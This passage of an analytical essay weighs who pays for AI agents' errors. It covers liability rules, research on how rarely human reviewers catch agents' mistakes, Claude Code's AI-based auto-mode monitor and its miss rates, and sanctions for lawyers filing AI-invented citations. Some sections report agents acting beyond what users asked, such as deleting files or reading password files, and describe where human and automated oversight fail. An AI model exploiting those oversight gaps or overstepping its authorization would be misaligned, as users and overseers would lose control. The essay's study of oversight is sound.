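A user who has paid for an agent's mistake might try to recover the money from the provider. Goodwin considers this the unsettled part of American law. No statute resolves it, so courts would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Goodwin's example is an agent that books a flight matching every instruction but leaves the passenger one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck their bags. The user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and the provider could answer that nobody mentioned it.

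The user may have a claim against the provider under agency law, since the provider may itself be the user's legal agent. But even if the provider exceeded its authority, Stern and Greenwood note that a court might ask whether the user ratified the purchase by accepting it afterward. A firm that notices the wrong bearings and uses them anyway could weaken its claim.

California's AB 316 stops a provider from blaming its AI's autonomy, but Baker McKenzie points out that it still allows evidence of comparative fault, so the provider could still argue that the user was careless. American courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses outside contract law, so the user's claim often depends on the provider's terms.

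The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will not help much with wrong orders either. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software. Providers cannot use their terms to exclude liability under it. But only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Someone whose agent erased family photographs might have a claim, but $90 spent on the wrong gloves is a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover. The buyer would need another basis for a claim, such as national contract law.

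### Choosing another provider

One reply is that users don't need a legal claim, because they can choose a better provider. If users pay for every error, an agent that makes fewer errors is worth more to them. The purchasing firm should be willing to pay up to $2,000 a month extra for an agent that halves its error rate, if it would otherwise leave the orders unchecked. A provider that could halve the rate for less than that would profit from doing so, even if it weren't liable for the errors. Companies can also compete by taking on the loss themselves, as American Express proposes to do.

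This works only if buyers can tell which agent is better. Error rates are difficult to measure, and Stocker and Lehr point out that many users will not know whose interests their agent serves. Users may believe that they alone control it while the provider or its advertisers influence what it recommends. The more a user depends on a personalized agent, the harder it may be to leave. Switching also does little for the user's legal position if every major provider disclaims the same losses.

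Large companies are better placed than households to avoid paying for an agent's error, because they can test agents before buying them and may have the expertise to customize them. They may also be able to negotiate a warranty or a higher cap on damages. A household buying gloves has to accept the standard terms and is unlikely to compare them for a $90 purchase.

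## What review is, and how often it finds the error

The purchasing firm gains from checking every order only if its clerk catches more than 75 percent of the wrong ones. In most experiments, people who review the work of AI systems catch a far smaller share of the errors.

### Detection and false alarms

Counting approvals doesn't show how well someone reviews. A perfect clerk would approve 990 of the firm's 1,000 orders, only 10 fewer than a clerk who never read any of them.

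The two clerks differ in their detection rate. That rate has to be considered alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of correct orders that a clerk stops by mistake. A clerk who rejected every order would have a perfect detection rate, but the firm would receive no bearings.

False alarms can cancel the whole gain from checking. If the clerk catches 80 percent of the errors, checking every order leaves the firm $200 a month better off. If the clerk also stops 2 percent of the correct orders, and each of those costs $10 in delay and phone calls, the firm loses that $200.

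Software that reviews an agent's actions also has to trade missed errors against false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has an "auto mode" in which a second AI model judges risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick filter missed 6.6 percent of dangerous actions but stopped 8.5 percent of actions in ordinary use. Adding a slower check of the actions it flagged cut false alarms to 0.4 percent, but the two together missed 17 percent of dangerous actions.

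With the quick filter's rates, the purchasing firm would catch about nine of its ten wrong orders each month and hold up 84 correct ones. With the combined rates, it would catch about eight and hold up four correct ones. Catching the extra wrong order is worth roughly $400, so the quick filter alone would be better only if clearing up each false alarm cost less than about $5.

### Why a reviewer misses an error

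Suppose the clerk approves a wrong order shown on the screen. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite having such evidence. The clerk sees that the request was for four boxes but assumes the agent had a reason to order forty. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) traces the idea to aviation research and later work on software that advises doctors.

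Complacency means watching a system less closely because it has been reliable. A complacent clerk doesn't open the request at all. Studies of people monitoring automated equipment established that reliability has this effect, and that the effect is worse when people have other things to do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) apply these findings to programmers who answer an agent's requests in the middle of other work.

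The clerk may also be tired. Sánchez notes that clinicians become less vigilant with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and research on software warnings has found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it.

Finally, even a rested and suspicious clerk may miss errors because they are rare. In laboratory versions of baggage screening, people missed a much larger share of the targets when targets seldom appeared.

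The remedy depends on which of these is at work. Shorter shifts help a tired clerk, but they don't make wrong orders more common, and a better agent makes them rarer. If the error rate fell from 1 percent to half a percent, and the clerk's detection rate fell from 40 to 30 percent as a result, the value of checking an order would drop from $1.60 to 60 cents.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

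Before auto mode became the default, Claude Code normally asked its user for permission to run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people handle these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers thought they were in a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

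Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands. The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but so could a growing expectation that every prompt is harmless, and the results don't distinguish between them.

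In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands they approve are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users aren't reading. But users are willing to say no, since they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

One explanation is that a plan gives users something to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval and finds that plans and previews of file changes show the user the most, while the single-line command prompts that are most common in practice show the least. A plan also comes once per task rather than dozens of times. But users may reject a plan that contains no error because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39 percent isn't a detection rate.

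Many users have stopped answering prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent have at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the user saw a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. For example, a prompt asking to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A user who approves such a prompt hasn't reviewed the command, because even a careful reading of the prompt couldn't reveal the error.

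A long run of approvals can mislead the people who design these products. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, and that providers shouldn't read it as growing trust. Lio's customers let their agent negotiate alone once they have gained confidence in it. If that confidence comes from a hundred proposals that someone confirmed without reading, it has little basis.

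Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published the experiment, so it had an interest in the testers doing badly. It also didn't report their false-alarm rate. The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose by approving the command, and some may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. The study therefore measures attention under those conditions, not the effect of a rule that holds people responsible for what they miss. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have helped them, and a clearly dangerous command ought to be easier to spot than one wrong digit in a part number.

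Anthropic also looked at real sessions, where users had something to lose. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because an AI model did the grading and the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work. But it makes it harder to attribute the whole result to bored testers.

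### What 13.6 percent is worth to the purchasing firm

If the firm's clerk did no better than these testers, checking every order would save 13.6 percent of $4,000, or $544 a month, but would cost $3,000. The firm would lose $2,456 a month by checking, and would save money only if each check cost less than about 54 cents.

Checking may not be worthwhile even for the largest orders, the 100 that would each cost $2,200 if wrong. Checking all 100 costs $300 and, if review finds 13.6 percent of errors, saves $299.

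The firm could improve on this by having the clerk check orders first thing in the morning, since a hundred orders a month is about five a day. At the 17 percent that testers managed early in a session, the checks would save $374 a month, for a profit of $74, if purchase orders are as hard to check as commands.

They may well be easier. A clerk who has bought bearings for ten years knows that the firm never needs forty boxes, while the testers were reading commands in a project they had no stake in. But the rate would have to rise from 13.6 percent to the 75 percent that checking everything requires.

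### People supervising agents

Other recent experiments have found higher detection rates. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people use a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 percent.

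In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done some checking beyond the required test. But in 23 of those 65, the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the example again wouldn't necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Five times, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant.

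Participants also usually didn't know when they had failed. In 79 percent of the cases where they handed in defective code, they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at four or five out of five. If a manager had asked whether they had checked it properly, they would probably have said yes and meant it.

Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Detection rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after participants had seen their results. Practice may explain part of the rise, but the rise still suggests that a clerk who never hears about missed errors has little chance to improve.

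A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, a clerk whose agent typically gets 99 orders right between errors will probably have stopped being more alert well before the next error.

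*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the closest experiment to everyday shopping. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who decided on each action separately blocked roughly 60 percent of those seven.

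Another group in the same experiment first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. Setting limits in advance, as OpenAI and Visa propose, spares users from repeated approvals only if the limits allow or block actions without asking the user.

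Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people review an agent's work after it has finished. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged answers that a web-browsing agent had found. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers. With a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, they recognized 65 percent. This improvement didn't come with more false alarms, since they accepted 92 percent of the right answers with the flowchart and all of them with the checklist. However, each display was tested on a different set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

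People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In a follow-up with twelve other employees, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with a detailed record of the agent's steps. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident than before when they accepted a wrong answer.

Earlier evidence from medicine shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent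 for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and no patient's care depended on the ratings, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a clinic.

People and AI can also do better together. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found in screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that AI helps most where a person can easily check its output, for instance by looking at the spot it has marked. A person can easily compare a part number with the original request, but judging whether the agent chose a good supplier takes more effort.

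| Experiment | Reviewers and task | Errors caught | How often the work was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers approving commands | 13.6% | One planted command per session |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people checking an agent's code | 39% | Four tasks in six, two of them without visible signs |
| Yan | Non-programmers approving each action | About 60% | 7 actions in 18 |
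| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 employees judging finished answers | 39% to 65%, depending on the display | Two answers in three |
| Dratsch and colleagues, as told by Sánchez | 27 radiologists rating mammograms | 20% to 46%, depending on experience | 12 suggestions in 50 |

The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the last column suggests a reason to take the lowest figure seriously. In all the other experiments, the AI was wrong about a quarter of the time or more, and people who see errors that often can learn to expect them. In this respect, Anthropic's testers were most like the firm's clerk, who sees one wrong order in a hundred.

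None of these people were doing their ordinary jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how developers supervise software agents, criticizes research on oversight for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual argument. A firm that wants to know how often its own clerk finds errors will have to measure it, for example by planting some.

### When nobody can follow the steps

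All of these experiments gave the reviewer time to look. Kolt (2026) doubts in *Governing AI Agents* that users will have that time. Monitoring is a standard way to control human agents, but Kolt expects it to be costly for AI agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. Their actions may also be unpredictable, and some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, are hard to evaluate even with plenty of time. People often hire an agent because they lack the skill to do the job themselves, so they are also badly placed to check the work. Kolt concludes that human oversight is not enough on its own, and that relying on it too heavily defeats the purpose of having agents.

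The purchasing firm's clerk can keep up with the agent's orders, since 1,000 a month is about 50 a working day. But the agent may compare dozens of suppliers and exchange many messages before placing each order, and nobody could follow all of that for $3.

One reply to Kolt is that users can review the plan before the agent starts and the result when it finishes, without watching the steps in between. A user can see that an order for forty boxes is wrong without knowing how the agent arrived at it. Many programmers already divide their attention this way. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look.

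This works only for errors that appear in the plan or the result. An agent can delete data or read a password file while writing good code, as Wu and colleagues point out. And a plan can't show decisions that the agent hasn't yet made. In an early test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people had an agent compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium. In six of the twelve runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed; the plan would have looked sensible, and the answer did too.

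*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further, arguing that people need to supervise agents while they work because reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch the agents' errors. For the purchasing firm, that seems too pessimistic about some errors and right about others. The clerk can spot a wrong part number by reading the order, but can catch a price that is $25 too high because the provider favors a certain seller only by repeating the search. Review also comes too late if the firm can no longer cancel the order.

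Kolt considers using other AI agents as monitors, and calls this promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. A failure could also do more damage if the monitors lead people to trust agents more. Auto mode is an early version of the idea. The developer Simon Willison pointed out that it let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. In earlier testing it missed 17 percent of a set of only 52 dangerous actions, though these had occurred in real work. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

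Having a person review commands after the automated check may not catch what the check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers refused 6 of them. The testers hadn't seen auto mode's verdict, and knowing it might make a reviewer less alert. Sánchez describes a small study of ten British breast-screening readers, whose median detection rate for cancers that an AI had failed to flag was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it.

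If the purchasing firm had an automated check as good as auto mode, it would still lose about $440 a month. A clerk who caught errors at the same rate, 6 in 116, would save about $23 of that, and the checking would cost $3,000.

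## Does being held responsible make people look harder?

Most of the reviewers in those experiments lost nothing by missing an error. If responsibility makes people more careful, the purchasing firm's clerk may catch more errors than the low detection rates suggest, but the effect would have to be large to make checking every order worthwhile.

Psychologists have long studied whether people make better decisions when they must answer for them. Outside the laboratory, the closest thing to a test comes from lawyers who file court papers written with AI, because they are personally responsible for the cases they cite.

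### Answering for results and answering for methods

Psychologists call it outcome accountability when a manager judges a clerk by how many wrong orders got through, whatever the clerk did. Under process accountability, the manager judges how the clerk checked, such as whether they opened the original request before approving the order. A statute that binds the firm creates only outcome accountability, and only for the firm, since the clerk may never hear about the loss.

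*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) is a review of research on when accountability reduces biases in judgment, leaves them unchanged or makes them worse. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. People who learn this only after making a decision tend to defend it. It also helps if the people asking for the explanation are well informed, care about accuracy and want to know how the decision was made. People who can guess what their audience wants to hear tend to say it.

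The clerk's position meets few of these conditions. The agent has already filled in an answer when the clerk first sees the order, and the clerk may well know the manager wants the orders out by noon. In *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 experiment, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable could lead them to emphasize either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

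Much of the early research favored process accountability, which would suggest that binding rules hold users accountable for the wrong thing. Later results are more mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgment in simple tasks, where each piece of information counts separately, but lost its advantage when the pieces interacted. Comparing a part number with a request is simple in this sense, but deciding whether a lower price makes up for slower delivery and a weaker warranty probably isn't.

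In a ten-month forecasting tournament described in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), forecasters who answered for their accuracy (outcome accountability) beat those who answered for their methods (process accountability), and the gap grew over time. Process accountability did, however, make people better at sharing what they knew. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but the clerk would find out only if someone traced each wrong box of bearings back to the approval.

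### Pilots, students and a computer that misses things

The experiments closest to the clerk's job come from aviation research, where a person monitors instruments while a computer points out what needs attention. The person can make an error of omission by missing a problem the computer didn't point out, or an error of commission by following the computer when the instruments contradict it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a study in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer aid. The students with the aid responded correctly to certain problems far less often than those who had only the instruments.

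Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, used the same kind of task to test whether accountability helps. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not held accountable for anything. Students held accountable for another part of the job, such as their speed, did not show the same improvement. Holding a clerk accountable for orders cleared per hour therefore probably won't help a firm catch errors.

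Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in a simulator, and it made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, checked the automation more, whichever group they were in. Feeling accountable may have led them to check, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The pilots' ordinary work may also have made them feel so responsible already that the experiment could add little.

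The computer's reliability may matter too. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017) describes an experiment in which 52 students had to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. So accountability helped when the aid was wrong 40 percent of the time, far more often than the clerk's agent is.

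### Told to be responsible, or told that the machine errs

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested the effect of telling people that they are responsible, which is much closer to what a binding statute does. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of a dashboard that rated them. Each task contained three planted errors. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognize the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by leaving the overview and opening an applicant's own pages.

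Participants got one of three sets of instructions and saw either a single matching score for each applicant or separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The rating format didn't affect how many detailed pages they opened or how well they chose. The instructions did affect checking, but not in the way Kupfer and colleagues had expected.

One group got only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. The third group read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterward.

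| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first and second task | Correct choices out of five, first and second task |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 and 8.4 | 4.1 and 4.5 |
| Basic, plus a warning about errors | 15.2 and 14.8 | 4.4 and 4.4 |
| Basic, plus responsibility | 10.5 and 9.9 | 4.2 and 4.2 |

In the first task, people who had read the warning opened 82 percent more of the detailed pages than the basic group, a statistically significant difference. In the second task, the clear difference was one level deeper, where the warned group spent about twice as long as the basic group on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. People who had read about their responsibility did not check significantly more than the basic group in either task. They did report feeling more responsible, so they had taken in what they read.

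The students in the flight simulator had to justify themselves, but the recruiters also expected to answer questions about their reasoning, though the questions never came, so this doesn't neatly separate the two groups. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people improve when they are responsible for the process of a decision, not for its outcome. That explanation fits only in part, because the questions the recruiters expected were about process. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that people in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway, so the basic group may have felt responsible too.

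The result may also be less of a contradiction than it looks. With about 30 people in each group, the estimated effect of responsibility in the first task was 2 extra pages, but the data are compatible with anything from 4 fewer to 8 more, so it is hard to rule out an effect as large as the warning's.

Responsibility may also give people a reason to find errors without making them think there are any. The recruiters who read about their legal duty were no more aware of possible errors than the basic group. Similarly, a firm that learns from its lawyers that it is bound by its agent's orders learns little about how often the agent makes mistakes. The economic argument assumes that the firm already has a rough idea of this.

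The warning made people open more of the detailed pages, but it had no measurable effect on whom they picked. All the groups chose about equally well, possibly because the task was easy. Participants averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Across the whole sample, people who opened more of the detailed pages chose better, but these more careful participants may have been better at the task for other reasons.

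### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, with names, dates and page numbers. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the law supports its arguments. A court can punish a lawyer who didn't inquire. The rule is a good test of whether responsibility makes people look, because the penalty can fall on the person who should have checked. But it depends on fault, unlike a rule that binds people to an agent's order no matter what they did.

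The check is also easy, because finding out that a case doesn't exist takes a database and some time but no fine judgment. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested an AI system that found every nonexistent citation planted in a set of briefs, according to their summary, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* So when an invented case reaches a judge, the lawyer most likely never looked it up, whereas a clerk who approves a wrong order may have looked and missed the error.

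Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. In a count of the database on October 12, Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found 1,492 American entries, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. The American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by October 12. The share involving lawyers seems to be lower in Britain. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classifies 18 of 100 confirmed or suspected entries as involving lawyers and 64 as involving people without one.

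*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) observes that people who represent themselves in court often don't know that AI can fabricate a case, and they lack access to commercial databases. Although an invented citation can lose them their own case, they may not know there is anything to find, like the recruiters who read only about their legal duty. Lawyers can hardly claim not to know any more, and some give lack of time as their excuse.

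### What the courts have imposed

In February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. The lawyer had filed a reply brief with several invented citations and then answered the court's questions about them evasively, according to *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026). The court wrote that it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

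A federal judge in Mississippi went much further in June. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides had filed briefs with invented citations. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the judge took all four lawyers off the case and, for two years, banned the two who came from other states from appearing in that federal district. Neither side had checked its own citations, even though its opponent had an obvious interest in catching fakes.

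Most penalties are smaller than that. Vaquill found a dollar amount above $1 in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median, counting both fines and the other side's legal fees, was $3,000. If checking every citation in a brief takes a lawyer two hours, worth $600, a lawyer who cared only about the money would skip the check whenever the chance of a $3,000 penalty was below one in five. Suspension, embarrassment and lost clients are further reasons to check, but they only have an effect if the lawyer thinks of them when deciding whether to look.

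The penalties also depend heavily on how lawyers behave once they are caught. In *Fletcher*, and in a Ninth Circuit case that ended in two suspensions, the judges based the severity partly on the lawyers' lack of candor. Courts have good reason to want prompt confessions, but a lawyer who files without checking and apologizes at once may get off lightly, which weakens the incentive to check.

Oregon's appeals court ties the amount more closely to the errors. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes a lawyer whose opening brief contained at least 15 false citations and nine invented quotations. Under the court's schedule, the penalty should have been at least $16,500, which matches $500 per citation and $1,000 per quotation. The court reduced it to $10,000, partly because the lawyer had adopted new verification procedures. This resembles the purchasing firm's $400 per wrong order,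 except that the lawyer pays only if somebody notices the errors, whereas the firm pays when the bearings arrive.

### Have sanctions worked?

Many lawyers and judges think sanctions haven't deterred lawyers from filing AI output they didn't check. Rodriguez (2026), who reviewed Rule 11 decisions on AI in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, calls the sanctions regime ineffective and argues that courts need to reconsider how much their penalties deter. The Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and judges' pleas. In 2025, a court in Indiana justified a heavier penalty on the ground that lighter ones had not deterred anyone.

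One reply is that a sanction mainly changes the person who receives it. Garner, a columnist on legal writing, thinks a lawyer who has paid one is unlikely to treat checking as optional again. That is plausible, but NYSBA's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* describes an exception, a case in which more than half of the fabricated citations came after the problem had been discovered. Even if Garner is right, a few hundred sanctioned lawyers are a small part of the profession.

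Courts may also threaten penalties more often than they impose them. Langham (2026) counted 524 American cases in 2025, of which 97 (about 19 percent) ended in monetary sanctions, and 668 in 2026 by late July, of which 58 (about 9 percent) did. Some of the later cases may not have reached the penalty stage, and the figures combine lawyers with people representing themselves, whom judges often only warn. Still, the figures are some evidence against the view that every court has lost patience.

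Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. This decline is the first sign that the problem might be shrinking, but Charlotin told Robert that the main cause was better AI models and tools, not more careful lawyers.

It is too early to be sure that the decline is real. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in the database at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years. If Charlotin's quarters go by the date of the decision, about 25% of the pre-2026 decisions were added after December 2025. The counts for recent quarters may rise in the same way.

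Earlier figures for the models don't show steady improvement either. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT that had been the free default between late 2023 and late 2025. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25 percent to 1.23 percent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent in GPT-5.1. If errors occur independently, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22 percent chance of containing at least one bad citation at the lower rate and a 74 percent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Models released in 2026 may well do better, as Charlotin believes, but these tests ended too early to show it.

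### The missing denominator

The number of reported cases depends on how many filings people draft with AI, how often the AI invents something, how often the filer fails to check, and how often somebody notices and a judge writes about it. Sanctions are supposed to make filers check more, but the count can rise or fall whether or not they do.

The database's American entries involving lawyers were on course for about 460 in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025. This increase doesn't show whether sanctions worked, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers drafted with AI. If that number tripled over the same period, reported cases per brief fell by about a quarter. If it grew by only half, reported cases per brief rose by about half.

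Detection may have changed too, because judges and opposing lawyers who have read about invented citations are more likely to look for them, and software makes looking easier. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations or all AI use in filings. A librarian writes in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) that the visible cases are only those where someone got caught and a court reported it.

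In science, we can come closer to estimating what share of references are hallucinated. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. To do a comparable audit for courts, researchers could pick filings at random, look up every citation, and compare the results before and after a court raised its penalties. Comparing Oregon with states that have no fixed penalty per error would help separate the effect of penalties from that of better models.

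The cases rule out the strongest version of the argument for binding rules, that personal responsibility is enough to make everyone check. Hundreds of lawyers skipped an easy check even though their careers were at stake. But they may be a small fraction of the lawyers who use AI. Liu and colleagues mention 633,000 civil cases pending in federal courts in 2025, and Charlotin doesn't think there are that many hallucination cases, all things considered. Perhaps most lawyers who use AI check every citation because of Rule 11.

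Some courts are now making the duty to check more explicit. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes similar proposals in California and Texas. Spelling out this step may help a lawyer who hadn't thought of it. But a lawyer's signature already certified a reasonable inquiry, and lawyers can sign another certificate without checking unless somebody asks what they did to check.

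### What responsibility could add at the purchasing firm

This evidence doesn't show how many more errors a clerk would catch because the firm is bound by its agent's actions. The flight simulator study supports a real improvement when people are held accountable for accuracy. The hiring experiment suggests that telling people they are responsible adds little by itself, and the example of the lawyers shows that some people don't check at all even when they face heavy personal penalties.

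Suppose, generously, that being held responsible doubled the clerk's detection rate from the 13.6 percent that Anthropic's testers managed to about 27 percent. Checking all 1,000 orders would then save $1,088 a month but cost $3,000. Checking only the 100 largest would save almost $600 and cost $300. So a binding rule could make selective checking worthwhile, but checking every order would still cost far more than it saved.

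To get even that much, the firm would have to pass on its responsibility in a form the clerk can act on. The clerk needs to know before opening an order that someone will ask about its accuracy, and needs enough time to compare it with the request. Showing the clerk some orders the agent got wrong would help, since in the hiring experiment the warning about errors increased checking more clearly than the reminder of legal duty did. The statutes require none of this, and a firm that merely forwards its lawyers' memo to the purchasing department has probably only reminded the clerk of a legal duty, as Kupfer and colleagues did with their responsibility group.

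## When checking leaves the checker worse off

Checking an order saves the firm money if the clerk catches a mistake, but if the clerk misses it and approves the order, the supplier's lawyer can later use the record of that approval against the firm. The economic argument for binding rules leaves out this risk because it assumes that checking never worsens the user's legal position.

### Two firms with the same wrong order

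Suppose two firms, Ashby and Birch, use the same agent, and each has bought four boxes of bearings a month from the same supplier for three years. One day each firm's agent orders forty boxes. At Ashby, a clerk sees the order on a screen and clicks "approve" without reading it. At Birch, the agent sends the order without showing it to anyone. Both firms now want to cancel.

Each order is attributed to the firm whose agent sent it, whether or not a clerk clicked to approve it. But under article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a firm may escape an order it could not reasonably have expected, if the supplier knew or should have known that the firm didn't expect it. Birch can point to three years of orders for four boxes. Ashby has the same history, but it also has to explain how it could be surprised by a number its own clerk approved.

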